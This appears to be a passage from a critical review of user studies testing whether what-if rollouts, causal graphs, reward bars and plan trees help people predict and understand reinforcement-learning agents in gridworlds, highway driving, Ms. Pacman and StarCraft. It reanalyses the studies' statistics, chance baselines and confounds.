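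One method from this group has faced a prediction test. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, produce a forced-action rollout from a move that the user names. They then compare this route with the agent's own, using models that they call influence predictors. There is one for each source of reward, and it learns only from that source:

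U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source *c*, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The bars around r_c make penalties positive, so the predictor for danger is high where the agent could quickly get into danger. If the alternative route averages higher on this predictor, the user reads that it passes through regions influenced by, for example, dangerous blue obstacles, and that the agent's own route "feels safer". A map beside the sentence shows the alternative route.

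In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether the agent would go up or down to reach a green square on each of three Minigrid maps. Some coloured shapes on the way were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. After the first answer, the software set which shape was dangerous so that that answer was always wrong. It then kept that setting, so people could learn from their mistake. Everyone saw the correct answer after each prediction, and three of the four groups also got an explanation.

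| What people saw besides the correct answer | Second map right | Third map right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative route and a sentence about danger | 90% | 95% | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Both routes and their average action values | 81% | 81% | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Map coloured by the agent's expected reward | 79% | 79% | 63% (12 of 19) |
| Nothing | 75% | 70% | 55% (11 of 20) |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

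(The head counts follow from the percentages and the total of 81.) Only the difference between the top group and the group without an explanation was statistically significant. The paper's account of the test is a little odd. It reports a χ² of 4.404 with three degrees of freedom, which would give p of about 0.22, whereas one degree of freedom would give p = 0.04. Fisher's exact test on the head counts also gives about 0.04. The effect is probably real, but it depends on a handful of people.

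It's much less clear that the rollout produced the gain. The group shown average action values also saw both routes on the map, and it beat the group given no explanation by 12 points, or about two people. That difference is the experiment's closest estimate of the what-if route's own effect, and it is far too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain came with the sentence, which named the dangerous colour. The second and third maps were hard only because people had to know which colour was dangerous, so a note saying "the agent avoids blue" might have helped just as much, but the experiment didn't test one.

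People's written reasons suggest how they used the displays. Alabdulkarim and colleagues found that 71% of those who read the sentence reasoned with the kinds of information it contained, namely objects and rewards. Only 28% of those shown action values did so, and many of the others relied on what they had seen the agent do before. Most people couldn't do much with two numbers such as 9.85 and 9.69, even though these contain, in a sense, the agent's reason for choosing a route. The sentences may have introduced errors, though, since the combined influence predictors matched the agent's actual choice of action in only 72% of cases, rising to over 90% where some influence was very strong. The paper also tested a second environment, based on a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, but only with automated checks and no participants.

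### Forecasting after altered states

Another kind of comparison is a counterfactual state, a situation in which the agent would act differently. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, argue that many such states are useless because the agent could never reach them. In the small grid at the start, moving the coin from C1 to C3 would make the agent in B2 go down, but no move can shift a coin. Their method looks for a counterfactual state by searching through sequences of moves from the current state. If someone asks "why not down?", it might offer D1, a cell three moves along the agent's usual route, where the agent does go down.

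The search minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

L = αR + βF + γS

R is the number of moves to the altered state. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would make those moves itself, so a low F means the path is typical of the agent. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent will then choose the action in question, which matters when the environment is partly random. α, β and γ are the weights.

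Gajcin and Dusparic tested the result in a user study, using a five-by-five grid in which an agent has to shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block the agent's shot, and it can chop them down or walk around them. They recruited 153 people and kept the 121 who passed the attention checks. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states. Each state came with the agent's action and two altered states, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. Participants then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without seeing any explanations.

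The 63 people who had seen RACCER's altered states got 76.2% right, compared with 70.9% for the 58 who had seen states from GANterfactual-RL, the generative method described earlier. The difference was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.0185) and would also be significant on a two-tailed test.

The study had no group without altered states, so nobody knows whether either method helped. Random guessing among the six actions (four moves, chopping and shooting) is a poor baseline for this game. It would be right about 17% of the time, but people who know the rules can already predict that a well-trained agent will shoot when it has a clear line to the dragon.

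The comparison may also overstate RACCER's benefit. When Gajcin and Dusparic checked the two methods on a fully trained agent in this grid, RACCER's altered states always led to the intended action, while GANterfactual-RL's did so only 58% of the time. They think a method built for images may not suit a small grid. If the examples in the user study were wrong as often, the 5-point gap could be due as much to false examples misleading the comparison group as to RACCER helping its own.

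The same participants had more trouble telling two agents apart by their goals. One agent preferred low-cost routes and the other preferred quick ones, whatever the cost. When asked which agent they would choose to save cost and which to save time, people in the RACCER group were right 53% of the time and people in the other group 59%. The groups did not differ significantly, and chance was 50%. Participants could predict about three in four moves and still hardly tell the agents apart because many moves are the same whatever the agent prefers. The agents differed most at walls, which one walked round and the other chopped down, so someone who has missed the difference can still score well on a test made up of representative states.

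### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Frost's comparison with more people, or with developers instead of Mechanical Turk workers, as Frost and colleagues suggested. Singh and colleagues tested their world-model explanations on people in 2025, but asked them to find the cause of a failure. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied methods based on altered states only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

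The strongest recent forecasting result comes from text explanations. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's run and predicted its next action, then read an explanation, marked any errors in it and predicted the action again. The odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times as high with the proposed explanations as with no explanation or either of two simpler kinds of text. Multiplying the odds by 4 would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, for example. The proposed explanations did not differ significantly from ones written by human experts.

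These effects are much larger than any in the rollout studies, but the task was different. People answered the same question before and after reading, so a text that described the agent's habit could nearly give them the answer. Frost's and Gajcin's participants had to predict behaviour in states they hadn't studied. The readers also had to look for errors in the text, which made them read it carefully, as someone using an explanation at work might not.

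*Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement-learning agents. How useful people found each kind depended on whether they were trying to predict the agent's behaviour or understand it. These are opinions about usefulness, not scores, but they fit the dragon experiment, where people who could predict most of an agent's moves had little idea what it preferred.

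## Do rollouts show people what an agent is trying to achieve?

In the dragon experiment, people who could predict three-quarters of the moves could still hardly tell which of two agents preferred to save costs. Knowing an agent's goal matters when conditions change, because the goal stays the same while the agent's old moves may be a poor guide to its new ones. Two groups of researchers have asked people directly what an agent had learned to pursue, one using what-if rollouts of a car on a highway and the other using recordings from Ms. Pacman.

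### How COViz chooses its clips

Amitai and colleagues published the final version of their paper on COViz in March 2024. COViz shows forced-action rollouts of a simulated car that can move one lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or keep its current lane and speed.

To make the clips, the program lets the agent drive 200 times. At every step it forces the second-best action and records seven steps, as in the small grid at the start. (The paper's text puts the forced move before the seven steps, but its pseudocode counts it as one of them.) This gives each step two futures, the real one and the forced one. If these drives lasted up to 80 steps, like the drives in training, there would be up to 16,000 pairs for each agent, of which participants saw four.

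To pick the four, the program scores each moment by how much the two futures differ in value at the end:

I(s) = |V(s_chosen) − V(s_forced)|

Here s_chosen and s_forced are the last states of the two futures, and V is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from a state. The program selects the moments with the highest scores, but no two clips may share more than five states. One video shows both futures, with a red rectangle that starts on top of the agent's car and moves away along the forced route. Amitai and colleagues settled on seven steps because the two routes need time to separate, but in a longer clip later decisions start to matter more than the one being explained. In their pilot studies, adding scenes made the survey longer and more tiring.

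The score counts only reward still to come, so it misses any difference in reward already received. In the small grid, an agent that goes up from B2 has collected the coin and is at C1 two moves later, while one that goes down is at C3 without it. The coin is the only difference between the two routes, but the score is 0 because the agent can expect 8 more points from either square. On the highway, one of the rewards is for changing lanes, and the score ignores any lane changes made during the clip.

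### Three drivers with different priorities

Amitai and colleagues trained three driving agents that earned points for the same three behaviours, weighted differently for each agent. An earlier paper from the same group, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the same weights and gave the agents nicknames.

| Driver | Changing lanes | High speed | Right-most lane | Crash |
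|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen (Agent 1) | 3 | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| Fast and Furious (Agent 2) | 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 |
| Dazed and Confused (Agent 3) | 8 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

Participants watched four scenes of a driver and then said which of two rewards the driver prioritized, for example high speed or changing lanes. They could go back to the explanations while answering. There were three rewards, so comparing every pair would take three questions per driver. The score is the share of pairs a participant ordered correctly.

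Both studies compared COViz with reward bars, which split the agent's expected reward into the three kinds, and with a display that combined the two. In one study, each participant saw one type of display for all three drivers, and a control group saw only summary clips. Amitai and colleagues recruited 147 people for this study on Mechanical Turk and kept 115 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. In the other study, 49 people (of 50 recruited) saw all three displays, each with a different driver, and no group saw only the clips.

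| What people saw | Separate groups | People | Same people throughout (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary clips only | 31% | 27 | – |
| COViz | 42% | 30 | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 31 | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 27 | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than COViz alone and the bars alone in both studies, and better than the summary clips in the study that included them. The effects were large. Based on the test statistics, a random person from the combined group would outscore a random person from the COViz group about 81% of the time, and one from the bars group about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. COViz and the bars did not differ significantly in either study (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064).

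The paper reports no test of COViz against the summary clips. This comparison matters most for what-if rollouts because it shows whether adding what would have happened under a different action helps people who can already watch the agent drive. The COViz group scored 11 points higher. With nine answers per person and, as before, a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −2 to 24 points. COViz may well help, but these groups were too small to show it.

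The researchers may also have recruited the control group after the other three. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), a short conference abstract, describes what appear to be the same two studies, but the one with separate groups has 90 people, three displays and no control group. The corresponding three groups in the later paper total 88 people. The later paper reports randomly assigning people to all four groups, but if the researchers recruited the control group separately, some of the gap could come from differences between the two sets of people.

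### How well would guessing do?

Random answers would be right a third of the time, which is why Amitai and colleagues describe the scores of COViz and the bars as better than random even though all of them are below 50%. Participants had three options because, according to the abstract by Septon and colleagues, they could pick either reward or answer that the agent was indifferent between the two. The questionnaire printed in the group's earlier paper has the same third option, worded "cares about both the same".

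People who saw only summary clips scored no better than the one-third expected by chance, while those who saw COViz scored 7 to 9 points above it and those who saw the combination about 30. But a third is a low baseline. All the weights in the table differ within each driver, so "both the same" was never the right answer. A person who ignored that option and guessed at random between the other two would average 50%, more than people achieved with either COViz or the bars alone.

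The third option, "both the same", also makes low scores hard to interpret. Someone who couldn't tell what a driver wanted might reasonably have chosen it and scored zero. If the control group chose it 40% of the time and got half of the rest right, it would score 30%, almost exactly its actual score. In that case, an explanation could raise scores just by making people more willing to choose one of the other two answers. The published results don't separate "both the same" answers from other wrong answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

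Amitai and colleagues repeated the study with scenes drawn at random from the agent's drives instead of the highest-scoring ones. When the scenes were informative, all three explanations helped, with no significant difference between them. When the scenes were uninformative, people did worse than "a coin toss" with COViz or the bars alone, and only the combination helped. The choice of scenes therefore matters at least as much as the choice between rollouts and bars.

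### Why the combination scored best

Amitai and colleagues argue that the two displays give people different information. The bars show why the agent chose an action, in terms of the reward it expects, and the rollout shows what would have happened if it had chosen another.

The Dazed and Confused driver shows why viewers of a video might need this help. If we assume that each reward arrives on every step when the behaviour occurs, and ignore speed and other traffic, the driver earns 5 points a step for staying in the right-most lane and 8 for constantly changing between other lanes. Weaving in and out of the right-most lane earns 8 for every change plus 5 on every second step, an average of 10.5 a step. The best policy therefore keeps returning to the right-most lane, and a viewer can't easily tell whether the driver is rewarded more for being in that lane or for changing lanes. Bars with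 a larger expected reward for lane changes would show that it is the latter.

The paper reports that the combination helped most with a driver of this kind, whose preference for changing lanes was hard to separate from its second preference, the right-most lane. The text calls this driver Agent 1, but the description fits Agent 3 in the paper's table of weights. One participant wrote that when the explanations were shown separately, "I was a lot more confused".

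It's less certain that the rollout caused the extra 15 to 19 points over the bars alone. According to the paper, the bars-only version showed expected rewards for the action the agent chose, while the combined version also showed them for the second-best action. The second set of bars could help even without the video, because it lets people directly compare what the agent would gain and lose. Neither study had a group that saw both sets of bars without the video, so the effect of the video can't be separated from that of the extra bars.

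In the study where everyone saw all the displays, the combination always came last, after people had practised with both of its parts. The study with separate groups avoids this problem and found nearly the same scores, so practice probably isn't the main explanation.

### The display people liked least

The 49 people who had seen everything also ranked the three displays. COViz had the lowest score of the three, but 28 people (57%) ranked it first, while 26 (53%) ranked the combination last even though it had the highest score. Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination caused mental overload, and one participant called it too confusing. The researchers suggest revealing the information in stages and letting people control how much they see.

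Satisfaction ratings would have been no better a guide to which display to choose. In the study with separate groups, the control group had the lowest score but gave the highest average rating, 5.4 out of 7. The other groups' average ratings were between 4.9 and 5.3, and none of the differences was significant. As in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments, a developer who chose the display people said they preferred would have chosen the wrong one.

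### One forced move is easy to undo

An agent can often undo a single forced move, which Amitai and colleagues count as a weakness of their method. Under the simplified rewards above, the Good Citizen would earn 16 points from two steps in the right-most lane. If the program forces it out, it earns 3 for the lane change, then 3 for changing back and 8 for being in its lane again, a total of 14. It ends up 2 points behind, and by the third step the two futures are practically the same.

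A quick return can still suggest to a viewer that the driver is trying to be in that lane. However, the Dazed and Confused driver would make the same return for a different reason, since going back earns it 8 for the lane change and 5 for the lane. The Good Citizen then stays there while the other driver leaves again, but an ordinary clip would show that difference just as well.

As a remedy, Amitai and colleagues propose forcing a sequence of actions instead of a single one. Van der Waa and colleagues' fading bonus, described earlier, is a softer way to do this. Amitai and colleagues also suggest letting users pick the alternative, which would suit a developer with a particular suspicion. They tested neither variant in their studies, so the scores for COViz apply only to a single forced move chosen by the program.

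### Four displays for Ms. Pacman

In October 2025, Towers and colleagues asked participants to pick an agent's goal from a list of four, rather than order its preferences. They trained a separate agent for each goal in Ms. Pacman, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The maze also has four energy pills, each of which turns the ghosts blue and edible for a while.

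| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for every time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for every time step alive |

The last goal is there because a developer also has to recognise an agent that is doing something no sensible player would do.

Each question showed a moment from the game and one of four displays. Towers (2025) explains in more detail how the displays work in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*.

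The display that replays what followed a similar moment finds that moment by searching stored play. It compresses the activity inside the agent's neural network at each moment to 16 numbers, then compares moments by those numbers. Similarity therefore depends on how the network responds to the screen as well as on what a person would see there.

The reward forecast comes from an agent with a modified network. For each move, the network outputs the expected reward at each of the next 40 steps, plus one number for all later rewards. These add up to the single action value that a standard network would output. Participants saw the 40 per-step rewards as a bar chart, with a sentence by the language model GPT-4o describing the pattern. Towers gave GPT-4o examples to imitate, including "The agent expects a reward of 4 in 5 timesteps".

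The other two displays, a saliency map and a sentence that named the agent's next move, concerned only that move.

Towers and colleagues used 20 moments, five for each goal, and explained what each of the four agents would do in them. They chose varied moments where a wrong move would have serious consequences. With four displays, this made 320 questions. The 100 participants, recruited online in North America and Britain, answered 16 each, four per display, so every question received five answers. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

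| Display | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | All goals | All except lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips after similar moments | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% | 56% |
| Reward forecasts | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% | 30% |
| Next-action sentence | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% | 30% |
| Saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% | 25% |

(The columns for single goals give the number of correct answers out of about 100. The last column follows from the counts in the thesis.)

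The clips did far better than the other displays and were the only one to beat guessing by a clear margin for every goal. With clips, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with about five expected from guessing. The advantage is much too large to be noise. The spread of individual scores implies a correlation of about 0.12 between one person's answers, towards the lower end of the range assumed in the earlier power calculations.

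Even so, people who watched the clips often mistook one goal for another. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, they chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" 46 times and the right answer 41 times. An agent heading for a pill eats the dots in its way, and an agent eating every dot eventually passes a pill, so a short clip may fit both goals. When the agent was trying to lose a life, the most common wrong answer was again "eat energy pills and ghosts". An agent with either goal runs towards ghosts.

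With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues think the features a network uses to pursue a goal may differ from the ones people consider important for it, so that a correct map leads people to the wrong conclusion.

### The future, or just a moving picture?

The two displays designed to explain the future ranked first and second, but the reward forecasts ranked that high only because of a single goal. The ranking therefore offers limited support for the idea behind rollouts.

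"Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards. Anyone who noticed that the bars pointed down could identify it without understanding anything else in the chart, and 51 of about 100 answers were correct. For the other three goals, people shown the forecasts answered correctly 30% of the time, the same as people shown a sentence naming the next move. They mostly realised that positive rewards ruled out "lose a life", which they chose in only 24 of 299 cases. Of the remaining answers, 32% were correct, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three goals. As far as these results can show, people learned from the forecasts only whether the rewards were positive or negative.

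The reward forecasts contained the information people needed to identify each agent's goal. According to the thesis, the agent that eats dots gets a reward every two or three steps, and the one that hunts pills and ghosts gets one every 20 to 30. The survivor gets half a point on every step. Over 40 steps, the dot-eater's forecast should show closely spaced spikes, the hunter's one or two isolated spikes, and the survivor's a flat line. The timing of later rewards is less certain, so the forecast spreads each of them over several steps. But people called the survivor a dot-eater 42 times and identified it correctly 27 times. Several said that the charts were hard to interpret, and someone who isn't used to thinking about rewards per time step may not see why a flat line means survival.

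Experience with AI didn't seem to help. The 39 people who said they had some scored 33% across all displays, and the other 61 scored 36%. Most of that experience was presumably not in reinforcement learning, so specialists might still read the forecasts well.

The clips were the only display of the future that clearly worked, and also the only one with movement. One participant, looking at a heat map, complained that the goal was "much harder to discern without movement or the wider context." The clips may therefore have worked because they showed the future of that particular moment, or just because they showed the agent in action for a few seconds.

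Separating these would require showing some participants clips of the same agent from unrelated moments, and none saw such clips. They would probably work fairly well, because an agent's goal doesn't change during a game. An agent that hunts ghosts will do so in many parts of the maze, so a clip from anywhere might reveal its goal. A varied selection of clips might even work better than the one clip most like the present moment. If so, finding a matching moment would add little, at least for identifying the goal.

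The next-action sentence is a weak control for a different reason. Towers checked the 20 moments and found nine in which agents with different goals shared the same best move, so the sentence couldn't have helped anyone tell those agents apart. Some sentences also described moves into walls, which the game doesn't allow, and several participants noticed.

What people learned from one display seems to have done little to distort the results for the next. Average accuracy was 31.7% on the first question and 30.7% on the last, so there was no sign that people improved. They received no feedback, and the agent's goal could change between questions.

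Seeing an agent move isn't always enough, however. In the highway study, the control group also watched an agent in action, but it scored 31%, when chance was 33%. The choice of goals may explain the difference. Towers and colleagues chose goals that would make their agents behave in visibly different ways, and people did worst with the clips where the behaviour overlapped. The three highway agents, by contrast, were all rewarded for the same behaviours and differed only in how many points each behaviour earned. People also had to work out an agent's whole order of preference, including which of two minor rewards it valued more.

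What-if rollouts should be most useful when agents have overlapping goals, since ordinary clips of two such agents can look alike until something forces the agents to choose. In Ms. Pacman, a rollout could force that choice by starting the agent halfway between an energy pill and a long row of dots. Towers and colleagues didn't test such a display. Their clips show only what an agent did in ordinary play, so the best score in their study was for a recording, not a what-if rollout. The evidence that what-if rollouts reveal goals still comes from COViz.

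## What have the StarCraft studies found?

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player builds a base, trains an army and tries to destroy the opponent. Most actions help the player only later. For example, a player builds barracks to train soldiers, and trains soldiers to attack. Explaining a single move therefore requires saying what it leads to. Researchers using simplified versions of the game have either described these consequences in words or shown people the futures that a planning agent predicts.

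### Answering "why not?" with a causal graph

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, used a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities in the game affect which others. Their agent had four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a soldier and attack. The graph had nine quantities, which the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists as the numbers of workers, depots and barracks, the number, health and location of the agent's units, the enemy's location, and the enemy units and buildings destroyed. Each arrow belongs to an action. Training a soldier, for example, makes the size of the army depend on two other quantities:

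army size = F(depots, barracks)

The researchers drew the arrows by hand, and a program learned functions such as F from recordings of the agent's training.

Suppose the agent builds a depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. In the paper's example, the agent has 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers. The program follows the arrows from each action to the goals. Both routes pass through army size to destroyed enemy units and buildings. The program then works out the conditions that would have made barracks the better choice, which here include having 3 depots. Only the number of depots differs from the real situation, so the user reads that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. A picture of that part of the graph appears beside the text.

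This is only loosely related to a what-if rollout. The user learns how an action generally serves the goal, but never sees what would have happened if the agent had built barracks at that moment.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people from Mechanical Turk, 30 in each of four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of a game. Three of the groups could also ask "why?" and "why not?" about any action. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would get 8 points out of 16.

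| Explanation | Average score (of 16) | Predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 | 68% |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 | 63% |
| Quantity that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

(The percentages follow from a second analysis in the paper, which gave no points for "I don't know".)

Participants shown the simpler causal graph scored 2.4 points higher than those given no explanation (95% interval 0.5 to 4.3), or about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. They also scored significantly higher than participants whose explanation named one quantity (p = 0.034). The more detailed graph did not differ significantly from any other condition. The chance level is uncertain because it is unclear whether the "three selections" mentioned in the paper included "I don't know". If they did, guessing between the two actions would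 score 50%, and the group without explanations had learned almost nothing from the clips. If all three were actions, guessing would score 33%.

People who read only that an action would probably increase some quantity did hardly better than people who read nothing, so mentioning a consequence isn't enough. The causal explanations added a link to the goal, a contrast with another action and a picture, and we can't tell from this experiment which of these helped. People may also have learned about the game from the explanations, rather than about the agent. Anyone who learns that soldiers require depots and barracks can better predict any sensible player. Many participants had such things to learn, since they rated their StarCraft experience at only 2 out of 5 on average. However, their experience did not correlate with their scores, and one might expect it to if knowledge of the game were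 what mattered.

People's ratings only loosely matched their prediction scores. They rated the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficiently detailed than the single-quantity ones, by 0.7 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale. Between the causal and no-explanation groups, only the ratings of sufficient detail differed significantly. The causal group predicted the agent better than the single-quantity and no-explanation groups, but its ratings of how well it understood the agent did not differ significantly from either group's.

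Madumal and colleagues had also expected better understanding to increase trust. Participants rated how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed, and none of these ratings differed significantly between groups. The researchers suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that the agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent played poorly, participants were right not to trust it more, but an experiment with a single agent can't show whether their trust was appropriate.

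### Naming a later action

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), began by asking 30 people to explain a StarCraft agent's behaviour in their own words. Apart from the agent's actions and features of the game, their 240 explanations most often mentioned something the agent would do later. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm freezes overnight and makes someone slip the next day.

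The new explanations therefore name the *distal action*, the later action that the present one makes possible. A neural network learns to predict it from recorded play. If a user asks why the agent trains a soldier instead of building barracks, the answer is that its army is smaller than the optimal 18 and that training soldiers enables an attack. The figure of 18 comes from a decision tree, a short list of yes-or-no tests that imitates the agent's choices. The tree addresses a weakness in the earlier method. According to the paper, that method's equations describe the game, so they explain why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it.

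Ninety people each tried three scenarios built with StarCraft's graphics and units. They saw a different kind of explanation in each scenario, so 30 people saw each combination of scenario and explanation. They made four predictions per scenario, choosing from three actions and "I don't know".

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
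| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives both figures for the causal explanations in the first scenario.)

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but they were significantly better than causal ones only in the building task. That was the only task that did not ask people to predict the agent's actions. Instead, the person controlled part of the map and had to say what they would do next to help the agent finish a series of structures. Telling someone which step the agent is preparing for comes close to telling them the next step in the series. The 31-point gain is good evidence that naming a future action helps a teammate, but the evidence that it helps people predict what an agent will do is weaker. The distal explanations also added the numerical threshold, which may account for some of the gain.

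The causal explanations did less well than in the first experiment. In the attack scenario, they beat no explanation by about the same 15 points, but the difference was significant on one test (p = 0.019) and not on another (p = 0.056). The difference wasn't significant on either test in the other two scenarios.

Both methods need someone to draw the causal graph, which may be infeasible in a larger game.

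### An agent with readable plans

In an experiment with saliency maps and reward bars in a simple strategy game, neither was clearly better. Researchers at Oregon State University suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its own, so they then built an agent that plans ahead.

The agent plays Tug of War, a game the researchers made with the StarCraft II engine. Two lanes connect the players' sides of the map, and each player has a base at the end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, a player can buy buildings in one of the lanes, and each building produces one soldier per wave. Of the three kinds of soldier, marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings and banelings beat marines. The soldiers march and fight by themselves. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins, and if all four bases survive 40 waves, the player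 with the weakest base loses.

The agent has three learned functions. One ranks the possible purchases so that the search can ignore the worst. Another, T, predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, given both players' purchases. The third, V, estimates the chance of winning from a predicted state. If the agent looked only one wave ahead, it would value a purchase *a* like this:

value(a) = min over b of V(T(s, a, b))

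Here s is the current state and b is the opponent's purchase. The agent assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and it chooses the purchase with the highest value under that assumption. The real search does the same over two waves, or one minute of play.

People can read the resulting tree because the agent represents the game in terms they also use, such as the health of each base and the number of marines in each quarter of a lane. Lam and colleagues warn that people won't be able to read the trees of agents that plan with internal codes meaningless to humans.

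### A fault that never appears in the game

Lam and colleagues had five of the system's builders, three software developers and two agent designers, look for faults in it. The five spent about four hours on 13 games the agent had lost, concentrating on moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly.

In one of these trees, the agent predicted that its bottom base would have almost no health left at decision 26, so the game would be over. But the search continued to a decision 27, which could not exist, and V gave the agent some chance of winning from there.

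Suppose, for example, that purchase A leads to the destroyed base and purchase B leads to a difficult position from which the agent wins one game in five. The correct values are 0 and 0.2. If V gives the impossible position after A a value of 0.3, the agent buys A and loses. Someone watching the game sees only a bad purchase, and a chart of action values makes that purchase look reasonable because 0.3 is more than 0.2. Only the tree shows the mistake, because it displays an empty health bar next to a 30% chance of winning. A what-if rollout from a simulator would also hide the mistake, because a simulator follows the rules and would end the game when the base fell.

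The team found several other impossible predictions. In one, the opponent had two immortals but no building that could produce them. In another, two purchases in the top lane led to different numbers of marines in the bottom lane, where neither player had done anything. After noticing the prediction, mentioned earlier, that a damaged base would regain health, the team wrote a script to search for the same error in six lost games. The script found it in four of them, at the decision before the defeat. This method is useful because a person has to notice an error only once, and a program can then search for other instances.

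The study provides limited evidence about the display because it had no comparison group and its five participants knew the agent better than anyone else could. It shows that experts can find real faults in predicted futures, but not how much faster or better they find them with this display than with other tools.

### The tree or the review?

People without that expertise may need help finding their way through a tree. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, borrowed a procedure that the US Army developed in the 1970s to discuss training exercises. Their version has seven steps:

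1. A facilitator explains the rules of the game and of the review.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the game and describes what happened.
5. The reviewer says why it happened, with the help of the agent's explanation.
6. The reviewer says what the agent should have done differently.
7. At the end, the reviewer sums up what they have learned.

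Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision under review.

In a first study, 11 students who played strategy games but had taken no AI classes reviewed one game using trees on paper. Many said the procedure kept their thinking organised. But several became certain of the agent's long-term plan, such as destroying the enemy's bottom base, even though the agent looked only two waves ahead and the tree showed no such plan.

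Only the second study bears on predicted futures, because it varied whether people saw them. Dodge and colleagues randomly assigned 22 students to two displays of the same agent, and everyone followed the review procedure. One group could explore the tree with its predicted states, while the other saw only the current state, the possible purchases and their values. The researchers then counted the students' written statements that clearly drew on the display.

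| Statements | With predicted futures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 23 | 7 |
| Inferences about the agent | 16 | 9 |
| Bug reports | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 20 |

The groups also reported different kinds of bugs. All four reports from the group without futures objected to the agent's strategy, such as leaving money unspent. People who saw the futures raised a few objections like these, but they also compared the agent's predictions with what happened and noticed, for example, that it had predicted the wrong number of marines.

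These counts favour showing futures, but only modestly. Dodge and colleagues report no significance test for them, and a few people who wrote a lot could produce a gap this size among 22. A larger display also gives people more to write about. The "bug reports" included remarks that the display was confusing, and nobody scored them against a list of real faults. Of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived, 10 only moved around the tree diagram or zoomed, without opening any further part of it. Among the 15 people who completed a workload questionnaire, those shown the futures reported less mental demand (a median of 11 against 14.5) but more frustration (9 against 3).

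In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) scored people against a list of ten faults that had arisen naturally in the agent. Five were in its predictions of the next state and five in its estimates of the chance of winning. The researchers exaggerated some of the faults because people in pilot sessions rarely found the subtle ones. One fault was a prediction that the opponent would have two immortals in the next wave, when the opponent had a single building that could make only one.

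The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI. They looked for problems at two decisions in a game they knew the agent would lose.

| | With the review (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall: share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Precision: share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

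All three differences were significant, though the difference in precision was only barely so (p = 0.046). The reviewers' average recall was about three times as high as the other group's. Khanna and colleagues describe the reviewers as almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities.

Both groups saw the same tree, so the gain is evidence for the review procedure, not for showing people possible futures. The procedure required the review group to answer extra questions about why the agent had acted and what it should change, and to finish one row of the tree before starting another. It let them label the problems they found. They also spent significantly more time on both decisions. Any of these differences might explain much of the improvement.

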